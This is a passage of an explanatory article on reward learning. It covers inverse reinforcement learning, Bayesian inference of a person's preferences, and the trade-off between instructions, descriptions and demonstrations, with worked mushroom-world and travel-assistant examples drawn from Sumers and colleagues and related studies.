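# Learning a person's lasting preferences from short teaching sessions and from the learner's own questions

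## What is learned from a teaching episode, and what it means for it to last

Reward learning is the branch of AI research in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do, say or choose, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. The evidence often comes from short sessions. Suppose a woman spends five minutes teaching a software assistant to book her travel. She books one trip to Lyon while the assistant records each step. She turns down a flight that leaves at six in the morning and says she would rather pay more than change trains twice. For months afterwards, the assistant books her trips alone, to cities she never mentioned.

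Those five minutes are a teaching episode, with the woman as teacher and the assistant as learner. A recording of her clicks would be enough to book the same trip to Lyon again, but to book any other trip the assistant needs some idea of why she clicked what she did.

That account usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Designers commonly build the rule out of features, the measurable aspects of an outcome, and weights, which say how much the person cares about each. For travel the features might be the price, the number of changes and the hour of departure. The reward of an option $a$ is then a weighted sum,

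$$R(a) = w_1\phi_1(a) + w_2\phi_2(a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(a),$$

where each $\phi$ measures one feature of the option and each $w$ is its weight. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to write down exactly how they trade one consideration against another. The assumption is convenient and has a cost. The list of features comes from the designer, and if the woman cares about something that isn't on it, a quiet carriage for instance, no amount of teaching will turn that into a weight.

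### Nine mushrooms

Real itineraries have too many features for arithmetic by hand, so this example uses a smaller world from *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which studied how people teach with words. It has nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three textures, and a guide who knows what each mushroom is worth to the tourists who pick them. The margins of this table show the weight of each colour and texture, and the cells show the reward for each mushroom.

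| | spotted (+1) | solid (0) | striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **green (+2)** | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| **red (0)** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The paper's text gives +1 as the true value of spotted and calls red and solid neutral; the other three weights are reconstructed from its examples. The full set of weights gives the same theoretical maximum that Sumers and colleagues report, 1.75 points a patch. Each patch tourists see has three different kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches. Someone who knows the weights and always takes the best mushroom collects 147 points over all 84, while someone who picks at random averages zero.

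Using six weights saves little when there are only nine mushrooms, but with five features of three values each, 15 weights cover 243 options. The weights also let a learner value things it has never met. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that used coloured shapes instead of mushrooms, gives the example of an animal tasting a banana. If the animal links the good taste to the ripe yellow colour rather than to that one banana, it also knows something about the next banana.

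### From choices to probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that is presumably pursuing it. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward is given and the system searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which a program learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded behaviour. Engineers then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

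People do not always choose what they like best. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality: a person picks better options more often, and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. The usual formula is the softmax,

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and $\beta$ says how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$, facing two mushrooms whose values differ by one point, she takes the better one 73% of the time; if they differ by three points, 95%.

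Given a formula for how likely each choice is under each reward function, the learner can use Bayes' rule to infer from observed choices how likely each reward function is. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions in this way. The result was a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior, rather than the single best guess that earlier methods produced.

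A small case shows the mechanics. Say the learner already has every mushroom weight right except one: it gives even odds to spotted being worth +1 or −1. The teacher stands in front of a patch with a red spotted, a red solid and a blue solid mushroom, and takes the red spotted one. If spots are worth +1, the three rewards are 1, 0 and −2, and at $\beta = 1$ the softmax gives her choice a probability of 0.705. If spots are worth −1, the rewards are −1, 0 and −2, and the probability is 0.245. The posterior probability that she likes spots is therefore

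$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.705}{0.5 \times 0.705 + 0.5 \times 0.245} = 0.74.$$

The same choice in a second patch of the same kind would bring the learner to 0.89, but a learner that assumed $\beta = 3$ would have reached 0.95 after the first. How much the learner infers from a single choice depends heavily on how careful it assumes the person is, and that choice alone doesn't show whether the assumption is right.

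It also gives no information about green, because the patch had no green mushrooms. These gaps do no harm while the teacher is present and the patches stay the same.

### How a learned preference fails to last

The task may change after the teaching episode. An assistant that learned a woman's preferences from a rail trip to Lyon may then have to book her a family holiday with a ferry crossing, where the options differ in ways that never came up before. The dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions change the situation, may also change. For example, a missed connection might mean a twenty-minute delay on one route and a night in a hotel on another. A reward function that leads to the right bookings under the old dynamics may lead to the wrong ones under the new, even though the woman's preferences haven't changed. Researchers call it transfer when a reward learned in one setting still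 produces the behaviour the person wants in another.

The horizon can also lengthen, so that the learner makes more choices alone. Suppose a learner has five of the six mushroom weights right but wrongly believes that green is worth nothing. Its mistake does not show in the patch above. But if it chooses alone across all 84 patches, always taking what it believes is best and breaking ties at random, it averages 1.42 points when 1.75 were available. It therefore loses an average of a third of a point per choice, and more than three points over ten choices, which is more than the best mushroom is worth. These losses only add up, but in travel a bad choice can also make later choices worse, as when a late arrival rules out every sensible hotel.

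A person's preferences can also change. If the woman has a child or a bad flight, the weights that the assistant learned correctly in March may be wrong by November. This preference drift is more awkward to test for than the other two failures. A researcher can test for transfer with only the original teaching data and a new task, but has to go back to the same person to detect drift, because it doesn't show up in the original data.

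### Several things called a horizon

Part of the difficulty in comparing results is that the literature uses one word, horizon, for quantities that can move independently.

The supervision horizon, which Sumers and colleagues write as $H$, is the number of choices the learner makes on its own before the person steps in again. In their foraging example, the guide walks with the tourist to a single patch when $H = 1$, and the tourist forages alone when $H$ is large.

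The planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker considers consequences. It is often set by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 0.1% with $\gamma = 0.5$. The horizon also affects what can be inferred about a person's preferences from her choices. A traveller who buys a cheap, non-refundable fare may care little for flexibility, or she may not be thinking about what happens if her meeting moves. The purchase alone doesn't show which is true, but in the first case the same fare would suit her next time, while in the second a refundable one may suit her better.

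A third quantity is the number of later tasks in which the learner uses what it learned. Suppose the assistant books twelve trips in a year, each trip takes six choices, and the woman approves every itinerary before payment. There are then twelve later tasks, and the supervision horizon is six choices. The planning horizon runs to the end of each trip, or further if loyalty points count. If she stops approving itineraries, the supervision horizon rises to 72 choices and the other two quantities stay the same.

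In the mushroom world, what a tourist picks in one patch has no effect on what grows in the next, so a learner that looks only one choice ahead loses nothing, however long it works alone. We therefore can't draw conclusions about long plans from findings about long supervision horizons in this world.

Measurements of AI agents use the word "horizon" in yet another sense. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the agent is likely to finish half the time. This measures ability and has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February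 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying The Information's account of the November update, puts the newest models at about a working week. These longer horizons make learning preferences correctly more important now than when the theory was new, because an agent can do a week's worth of work based on a misunderstanding of five minutes' teaching.

### From watching an expert to playing a shared game

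The idea of recovering a reward from behaviour goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued for learning the reward function rather than just copying the expert's policy (the rule for which action to take in each situation) because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

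The travel case supports that claim. "Take the 9:05" is useless once the timetable changes, and the assistant can't tell from that rule which train to choose instead. "Arriving before noon is worth thirty euros to her" still applies, because the assistant can use it to search the new trains for the one that scores best. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, make the general point that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while a learned reward function only needs to be extended to new situations.

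The claim that rewards transfer better than policies depends on having learned the right reward. Ng and Russell saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that values everything at zero and so makes every action as good as any other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for some kinds of data, a reward learned under one set of dynamics carries no guarantee under sufficiently different ones. The claim is therefore best read as being about true rewards, and it takes proofs and experiments to establish how far it holds for inferred ones.

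Classical IRL also has the learner watch an expert who behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought this a poor model of teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible in front of a robot never shows it where the spare beans are, and the robot never gets to ask what the steam button does. (Nor should the robot, having learned that people want coffee in the morning, start wanting coffee.)

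The paper's alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for the person's preferences. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players see the current situation, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The dynamics then produce the next situation, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer adding a bonus for either. The paper also proves that the best pair of strategies can depend only on the current situation and the robot's posterior over $\theta$, rather than the full history of play.

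In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Her $\theta$ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. If she acts as though alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot running plain IRL concludes that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1, settles on the average, 0.75, and makes ninety paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 points on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes fifty of each, worth 50. She does better with the mix she likes slightly less because the robot learns more from it.

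The definition holds $\theta$ fixed for the whole game, so teaching and asking both have a place in it and preference drift has none.

Building and testing a learner like the travel assistant follows roughly this order. The designer first chooses the form of the teaching (a demonstration, a sentence, or a choice between two itineraries) and then decides how the learner should interpret it, including whether to assume that the person meant to teach. Before the assistant works alone, someone has to check the inferred reward on tasks and over horizons that the teaching did not cover. If the check raises doubts, the learner can ask questions, which must be worth the person's time. Finally, the learner has to keep what it has learned up to date, because months later the woman may want something else.

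## Choosing what the person should say: instructions or descriptions

The woman with the travel assistant can give it an instruction, which says what action to take, such as booking the 9:05. She can also give it a description, which says how good or bad a feature is, such as that she would pay a good deal to arrive before noon. The description may not settle today's booking, as the instruction does, but it still applies when the timetable changes. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the source of the mushroom world, Sumers and colleagues formalized this trade-off and showed that the better choice depends on the supervision horizon $H$.

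### What an utterance is worth

The guide in the model sees the first patch the tourist will visit and may say one thing. The model is based on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory from cognitive science in which a speaker chooses words to make the listener's beliefs more accurate. The guide instead cares only about the points the tourist collects.

If the tourist will visit $H$ patches, the guide can see one of them and knows nothing about the other $H-1$. The value of an utterance $u$ is therefore

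$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch after hearing $u$, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the expected reward averaged over all 84 possible patches. At $H=1$ only the visible patch counts, and as $H$ grows its share shrinks towards nothing.

To calculate these two numbers, the guide has to predict how the tourist will respond to an utterance. The model assumes the tourist is a literal learner, who takes every utterance at face value. An instruction names a particular mushroom, and the learner takes that mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. A description, such as "green is +2", gives one of the six features a value from −2 to +2. Before hearing a description, the learner treats all five values as equally likely for every feature,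 so it expects every mushroom to be worth zero. The description sets one feature's value and leaves the learner's beliefs about the other five unchanged. The learner then chooses by the softmax rule with $\beta = 3$, so it nearly always takes the mushroom it believes is best.

### One patch, worked through

Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2).

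"Take the spotted red" earns 1 point in this patch. Of the 84 possible later patches, 28 include a spotted red, and the tourist earns 1 point in each of those. In the other 56 the tourist picks at random from mushrooms that are not spotted red. All nine values add up to zero, so the remaining eight add up to −1 and average −1/8. The expected reward in a later patch is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\right) = 0.25.$$

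"Green is +2" does badly at first. The visible patch has nothing green, so the tourist picks at random and expects $(1-1-2)/3 = -0.67$. But 64 of the 84 patches have at least one green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 points on average. The softmax learner occasionally misses, which brings the average in those patches down to 1.99. In the 20 patches without green it picks at random among reds and blues, which average −1. So a later patch is worth

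$$\frac{64\times 1.99 + 20\times(-1)}{84} = 1.28.$$

Over $H$ patches, the instruction yields a total of $1 + 0.25(H-1)$ and the description yields $-0.67 + 1.28(H-1)$. The totals are equal at $H \approx 2.6$, so a guide choosing between these two sentences should give the instruction to a tourist who visits one or two patches and the description to one who visits three or more.

The guide has other options. This table shows the results of the same formulas for five utterances, with the average reward per patch in the last four columns.

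| Utterance | Visible patch | Later patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

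Leaving the false sentence aside for now, the best thing to say changes at every step. It is first the instruction for one patch, then the description of spots, then of blue, then of green. The paper's simulated guide moved in the same order. It began with utterances that pick out the spotted red mushroom, then gave the warning about blue, and then described the feature that matters most overall, which doesn't appear in the visible patch.

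At long horizons, even the best instructions can't match descriptions. By the arithmetic above, an instruction to take a mushroom worth $r$ points earns an average of $r/4$ points in each later patch. "Take the spotted green", which names the best mushroom, therefore earns only 0.75, compared with 1.28 for "green is +2".

At $H=1$, instructions do better than descriptions. A guide limited to instructions reaches the maximum average of 1.75 points over all 84 starting patches, because the guide can always name the best mushroom in sight. Descriptions come close, mainly because a patch has only three mushrooms and one feature is often enough to single out the best. The advantage of instructions at short horizons grew when patches had more mushrooms. An earlier paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), used only simulations. In them,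 guides who could use both kinds of utterance gave only descriptions once $H$ was above 2.

### Working back from the words to the preference

So far the learner has taken every sentence literally. A pragmatic learner assumes that a helpful guide had a reason to choose that sentence over the others available, and uses Bayes' rule to infer her weights from the choice. If the learner knows $H$, it can score every possible set of weights by how likely a guide with those weights would be to say the same thing. The guide is noisily rational, so she picks utterances by a softmax over $U$.

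In practice, the learner seldom knows what horizon the teacher had in mind. A guide who says "Take the spotted red" may be thinking only of this patch or giving advice for life. If she was thinking only of this patch, the learner can infer that spotted red is better than the two mushrooms next to it, but can infer nothing about green. If she was thinking of many patches, the instruction's value to her is close to $r/4$, so she would hardly have chosen an instruction unless spotted red was among the best mushrooms anywhere. A learner that wrongly assumes a long horizon will therefore overrate spotted red. In the earlier paper's simulations, such a learner did worse than one that took the guide literally.

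The remedy in both papers is to infer the horizon and the weights together:

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w),$$

where $w$ is the set of weights, $s$ the visible patch and $u$ the utterance. The authors gave equal prior probability to horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.

A simplified case shows how the learner can infer the horizon $H$ from what the guide says. Suppose the learner already knows the weights, the guide can only give the instruction "take the spotted red" or the description "green is +2", and $H$ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. With a softmax of $\beta = 3$ and the values in the table, a guide with $H=1$ gives the instruction 99% of the time, and a guide with $H=4$ gives it 26% of the time. The learner's probability that $H=1$ therefore rises from 50% to 79% after the instruction and falls to under 1% after the description.

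The learner therefore infers from an instruction what the guide wants on this occasion, and from a description what the guide wants on every occasion. It also learns from what the guide left out. After "green is +2", the pragmatic learner assigns a low probability to any texture being worth +2 or −2, since a guide looking far ahead picks the most important features to mention.

### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

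To find out whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online, taught them the weights and tested them. Each participant then advised 28 tourists. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch followed by zero, one or three unknown ones, so $H$ was 1, 2 or 4. Participants picked their utterances from drop-down menus, and the researchers removed the neutral features and the value zero from the description menu to make instructions and descriptions about equally easy to produce. Participants did not see what the tourists did next. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks produced 2,772 utterances. Sessions lasted 18.5 minutes on average.

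Participants mostly gave instructions when $H$ was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4. Nearly all of them used both kinds (96 of the 99 according to the paper's text, 93 according to its appendix). Most of the shift came between one patch and two. The change from two to four was much smaller and only just statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). People seem to have responded more to whether the tourist would be alone than to how long the tourist would be alone.

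The researchers then gave every utterance to several learners and measured how well each learner would do in an average later patch. As before, random picking earns 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75. They also let each learner keep learning from its own experience over 25 choices and recorded its regret, the total reward it lost compared with always taking the best mushroom.

| Learner | Reward per later patch | Regret after 25 choices |
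|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing, learns alone | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The learner that inferred the horizon $H$ did slightly better than the learner that knew it. The paper attributes this to participants who did not follow the theory exactly. If a participant had a four-patch tourist but was thinking about only one patch, a learner that doesn't assume four can interpret her more easily. But the gap is only 0.01, and the learner that knew the horizon did better on regret, so I would call it a draw. That is still a good result for the learner that infers $H$, since a deployed system won't know the horizon.

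Assuming $H=4$ did little harm here, even though the simulations gave reason to avoid long assumed horizons. This must be partly because about two thirds of the tourists really did have more than one patch ahead of them. The same assumption could perform much worse with a teacher who mostly supervised closely.

One weakness is that the paper sets the guide's assumed reliability, the $\beta$ in her softmax, to the value that worked best on these same participants. The choice seems to matter less than it might, because over the whole range tested, from 1 to 10, the two learners that knew or inferred $H$ never fell below 0.85, still above the literal learner's 0.79.

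Almost all the benefit of pragmatic reading came from instructions. Compared with the literal learner, the learner that inferred $H$ gained 0.42 points per later patch on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. This suggests reading instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally, which is simpler than the paper's method. By the same figures, that mixture would have averaged about 0.97, but it would need a test on new participants because it was chosen after seeing the results.

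The regret figures show another disadvantage of taking instructions literally. The literal learner in that simulation obeyed its instruction whenever the named mushroom was available, but 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best of all those in the simulation. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after its own experience had shown that spotted green ones were better. The pragmatic learners used the utterance only as evidence about the weights, so later experience could override it.

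### True sentences and useful ones

The false sentence in the first table, "spotted is +2", beats every true one at $H=2$ and $H=3$. The exaggeration makes the literal tourist take the spotted mushroom more reliably, and the model doesn't penalize the guide for saying something false. Sumers and colleagues had already described this kind of nonliteral speech in the 2021 paper with coloured shapes.

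The human guides almost never exaggerated. When they described spots, they regularly chose +1, even where +2 would have earned the tourist more. This explains the small loss on descriptions. The pragmatic learner expects exaggeration, so when it hears "spotted is +1" it keeps a fair amount of probability on other values, even though the person meant exactly +1. The paper presents the guides' truthfulness as good news for reward learning, because a learner that can count on the truth may draw stronger conclusions than the paper's learner did.

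It is less clear how far the learner can count on people to tell the truth. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, built a game in which a true statement can be useless and a false one useful. Participants cared about both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions. When the two conflicted, they made graded trade-offs rather than always putting one first. The mushroom guides may have stuck to the truth partly because doing so barely reduced how useful they could be in their game.

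All these models assume that the speaker wants the listener to do well. *How to talk so AI will learn* takes this assumption from the theory of cooperative conversation, and it is reasonable when the teacher is the person the learner works for. It may not hold for the airlines and hotels whose text a travel assistant also reads. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) models how human listeners weigh an adviser's incentives and intentions before believing the advice. In two online experiments with 626 and 555 participants, people's inferences in scenarios involving financial, property and medical decisions closely tracked the model. A learner that hears from several parties would need to weigh their incentives and intentions in a similar way before applying pragmatic inference to any of them.

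### When people can say anything

*How to talk so AI will learn* lists its main limits: the teacher makes a single utterance with no dialogue, the learner already knows what every word means, and each choice is over in one step. Another limit matters for the woman and her assistant. The participants were passing on weights they had memorised a few minutes earlier, so they knew that spots were worth exactly +1. Few people know their own preferences about train changes that precisely.

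Two other studies let people write freely instead of choosing from menus. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played ten rounds of a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Teachers praised or criticised the last round in 63% of rounds, gave descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and gave instructions about what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better") in only 6%. They tended to move from descriptions to praise as the learner improved, but the trend reversed after a round in which the learner did badly.

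Instructions were rare, which fits the theory, since the learner would face a new set of shapes each round. But the paper gives a more mundane reason, that each round offered 124 possible combinations of objects and spelling out the best one is hard work. The mushroom model leaves out the guide's effort, and in it more options make instructions *more* attractive at short horizons. When people have to type the sentences themselves, more options may well have the opposite effect.

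To learn from such messages, their system reduces each one to a sentiment score $\zeta$ and a list $f$ of the features it is about, then fits weights $w$ so that $\zeta \approx f \cdot w$. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16, which applies only to yellow. "Top left would have been better" scores +17, which is spread over the features of all the objects in that corner. The score for "good job" is spread over the features of whatever the learner collected. A pragmatic version adds two rules of thumb. It treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as approval, and with each message it slightly lowers the value of features the teacher doesn't mention.

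The researchers paired 148 new people with these programs. The literal version reached 34.7% of the best possible score, a small neural network trained on the earlier games reached 35.0%, and the pragmatic version reached 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own score, had reached 44.3%. The second rule of thumb worked in a game with a handful of shapes and colours, most of them not worth collecting. I doubt it would suit travel, where it would count against every comfort the woman forgot to mention.

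A further test measured how well each kind of message transfers to new levels. The researchers drew messages at random from the whole collection, gave the pragmatic program only one kind at a time, and scored it on 100 new levels. It scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with instructions. This order agrees with the mushroom calculation, and this test used people's own words.

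Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied a task closer to the travel assistant's. They paired online workers to play a flight-booking game, with one as the customer and the other as the assistant. The customer was assigned weights on eight features, such as carrier, price and number of stops. Each round offered three flights, and the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite or ask her which flight she wanted. The assistant earned more by guessing correctly without help, so the customer had reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

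What people wrote was often neither a clean instruction nor a clean description. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and also gives away part of a preference. Lin and colleagues therefore treated every utterance as a blend,

$$P(u) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u),$$

where $P_{\text{action}}$ is the chance that someone would say $u$ to get the right flight booked now, $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the chance that she would say it to describe her tastes, and $\alpha$ is her "nearsightedness". Suppose she asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it happens to be the expensive one. From the flight alone, a learner would suspect that she likes paying more. Her words suggest that the airline was the point and leave open whether she would rather pay less.

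Each learner had to pick the customer's favourite from each of 1,000 random sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A learner that used only the flight the customer meant was right 52.8% of the time, one that used only the descriptive content of her words 57.8%, and one that combined the two 59.1%. The combined learner did about as well as one that knew three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest. Its gain over the descriptive learner is small but statistically significant. The evaluation used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, so an average customer would probably be harder to learn from.

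The nearsightedness $\alpha$ works much like $1/H$ in the mushroom formula, but Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 for every utterance. They also found that accuracy would rise to 62.9% if an ideal learner used whichever reading suited each round better. A learner could try to get that gain by inferring the horizon from the sentence, as the mushroom learner does, but nobody in these studies tested this on free text.

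The flight game also qualifies the case for descriptions. Early in a game, most of the information came from the customers' words. Later, customers kept mentioning the same few features they felt strongly about, while each new flight they asked for gave information about all eight. The blend's advantage over the descriptive reading therefore grew with the number of utterances. A single description is more useful than a single instruction if the learner will work alone, but a year of instructions from the same woman would reveal trade-offs that she never put into words.

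### Showing instead of telling

A person can also teach by performing the task instead of using words. In *Show or tell*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared language with demonstration in a similar game. Each object had one of two colours, one of two shapes and one of two fills, and a hidden rule decided which of the eight combinations were good. Half the teachers sent chat messages and the other half replayed the level while the learner watched. Afterwards each learner had to give the value of all eight kinds of object.

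With a simple rule, such as "blue is good", both methods worked. As the rules became more complex, learners did worse under both methods, but the performance of those who had watched demonstrations dropped more. They also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude only that triangles are good, although the real rule also depends on colour and fill.

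A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Chat teachers who couldn't see these features had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrators were hardly affected. So language did well in the first experiment because teacher and learner had common names for the features that mattered. Similarly, the woman can describe her dislike of tight connections only if the assistant has a feature that corresponds to "tight", but she can avoid such connections in front of it without that shared feature.

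An earlier study, *Show or Tell* (2020), described demonstration as robust but nonspecific. It also found a drawback to the precision of language, since many teachers who used chat named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned the worthless ones late or never. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) replaced the people with artificial agents that developed their own signals. The comparison again depended on difficulty, with demonstration working better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language was also less affected when the teacher was not very competent. This is consistent with the experiment with hidden features, because a teacher can be poor at a task and still have the words to describe it.

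These comparisons involve simple yes-or-no rules and one-way communication. Sumers and colleagues point out that people teach dance, sport and surgery largely by demonstration, despite having large vocabularies for all of them. They also note that natural teaching often combines demonstration with language, as when a cook talks through what she is doing. None of the experiments here tested this combination.

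The methods also divide the work differently between teacher and learner. In the harder version of the second experiment, demonstrators found the game easy but their learners found it hard, while chat teachers and their learners agreed about how hard it was. Demonstrating was easy partly because most of what the teachers did would have looked the same if they had been playing for themselves, even though they knew they were teaching and being watched. In 75% of demonstrations, they simply earned the highest score available.

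## Deciding whether to read the person's behaviour as teaching

When the woman books a trip in front of the assistant, she may be showing it how she likes to travel, or she may only be trying to get to Lyon. Most of her clicks would look the same either way, as they did for the demonstrators in the game with coloured shapes. The learner still has to choose a reading, because the few clicks that differ can mean different things. If she books a slower train, the literal reading is that she likes it or made a mistake, while the pragmatic reading is that she may have booked it to show the assistant something about her preferences.

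### Showing and doing

Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe demonstration as doing an ordinary task while also communicating. Because the person and the observer both know that the demonstration is meant to convey something, a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration takes on a meaning it would not otherwise have.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people act differently when they teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which reuses the data, describes the second of the two experiments. Sixty online participants moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group was told that another person would watch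 them and then play in a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well. People in the teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly, which nobody who only wanted to reach the goal had a reason to do. *Showing versus Doing* also reports that standard IRL algorithms, which assume that nobody is teaching, benefited from the teaching behaviour.

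Under that scoring, a loop over safe tiles took extra time but lost no points. Detours in real life usually have some downside, so suppose that a detour here loses a point. The person knows whether orange is safe, and the learner thinks it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The direct route avoids orange and earns 10 points. A longer route crosses one orange tile and earns 9 points if orange is safe, or 7 if it is dangerous.

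Someone who only wants points should never take the longer route. With the softmax at $\beta = 1$, she takes it by mistake 27% of the time if orange is safe and 5% if orange is dangerous. A literal learner that sees her take the longer route therefore puts the probability that orange is safe at $0.269/(0.269+0.047) = 0.85$.

Suppose instead that she is teaching, and adds to her own points 10 times the probability that this literal learner will assign to the truth. If orange is safe, the detour is worth $9 + 8.5 = 17.5$ to her and the direct route $10 + 4.3 = 14.3$, so she takes the detour 96% of the time. If orange is dangerous, she takes the detour less than 0.1% of the time. A pragmatic learner uses these percentages instead to interpret her choice. The table gives the probability that orange is safe under each reading.

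| What the learner sees | Literal reading | Pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detour across orange | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Direct route | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Under both readings, the detour is good evidence that orange is safe, but the two readings differ on the direct route. The pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher would have crossed an orange tile if it were safe, so it concludes from the direct route that orange is almost certainly dangerous. This inference is sound if the person is teaching, but not if she is just in a hurry.

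### When each side anticipates the other

The teacher in this example planned for a literal learner. If she knew the learner was pragmatic, she might plan differently, and the learner might then interpret her differently, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoided this regress by looking for a way for the teacher to act and a way for the learner to interpret her that fit each other. They started from the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows.

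Let $Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ be the total reward the pair can expect if the human takes action $a_H$ and the robot takes $a_R$ in situation $s$, when the robot's posterior is $b$ and the human's true preference is $\theta$. Three relations tie everything together:

$$P(a_H \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)}$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

$$Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta) = r(s,a_H,a_R;\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',b',a_H',a_R';\theta)\right]$$

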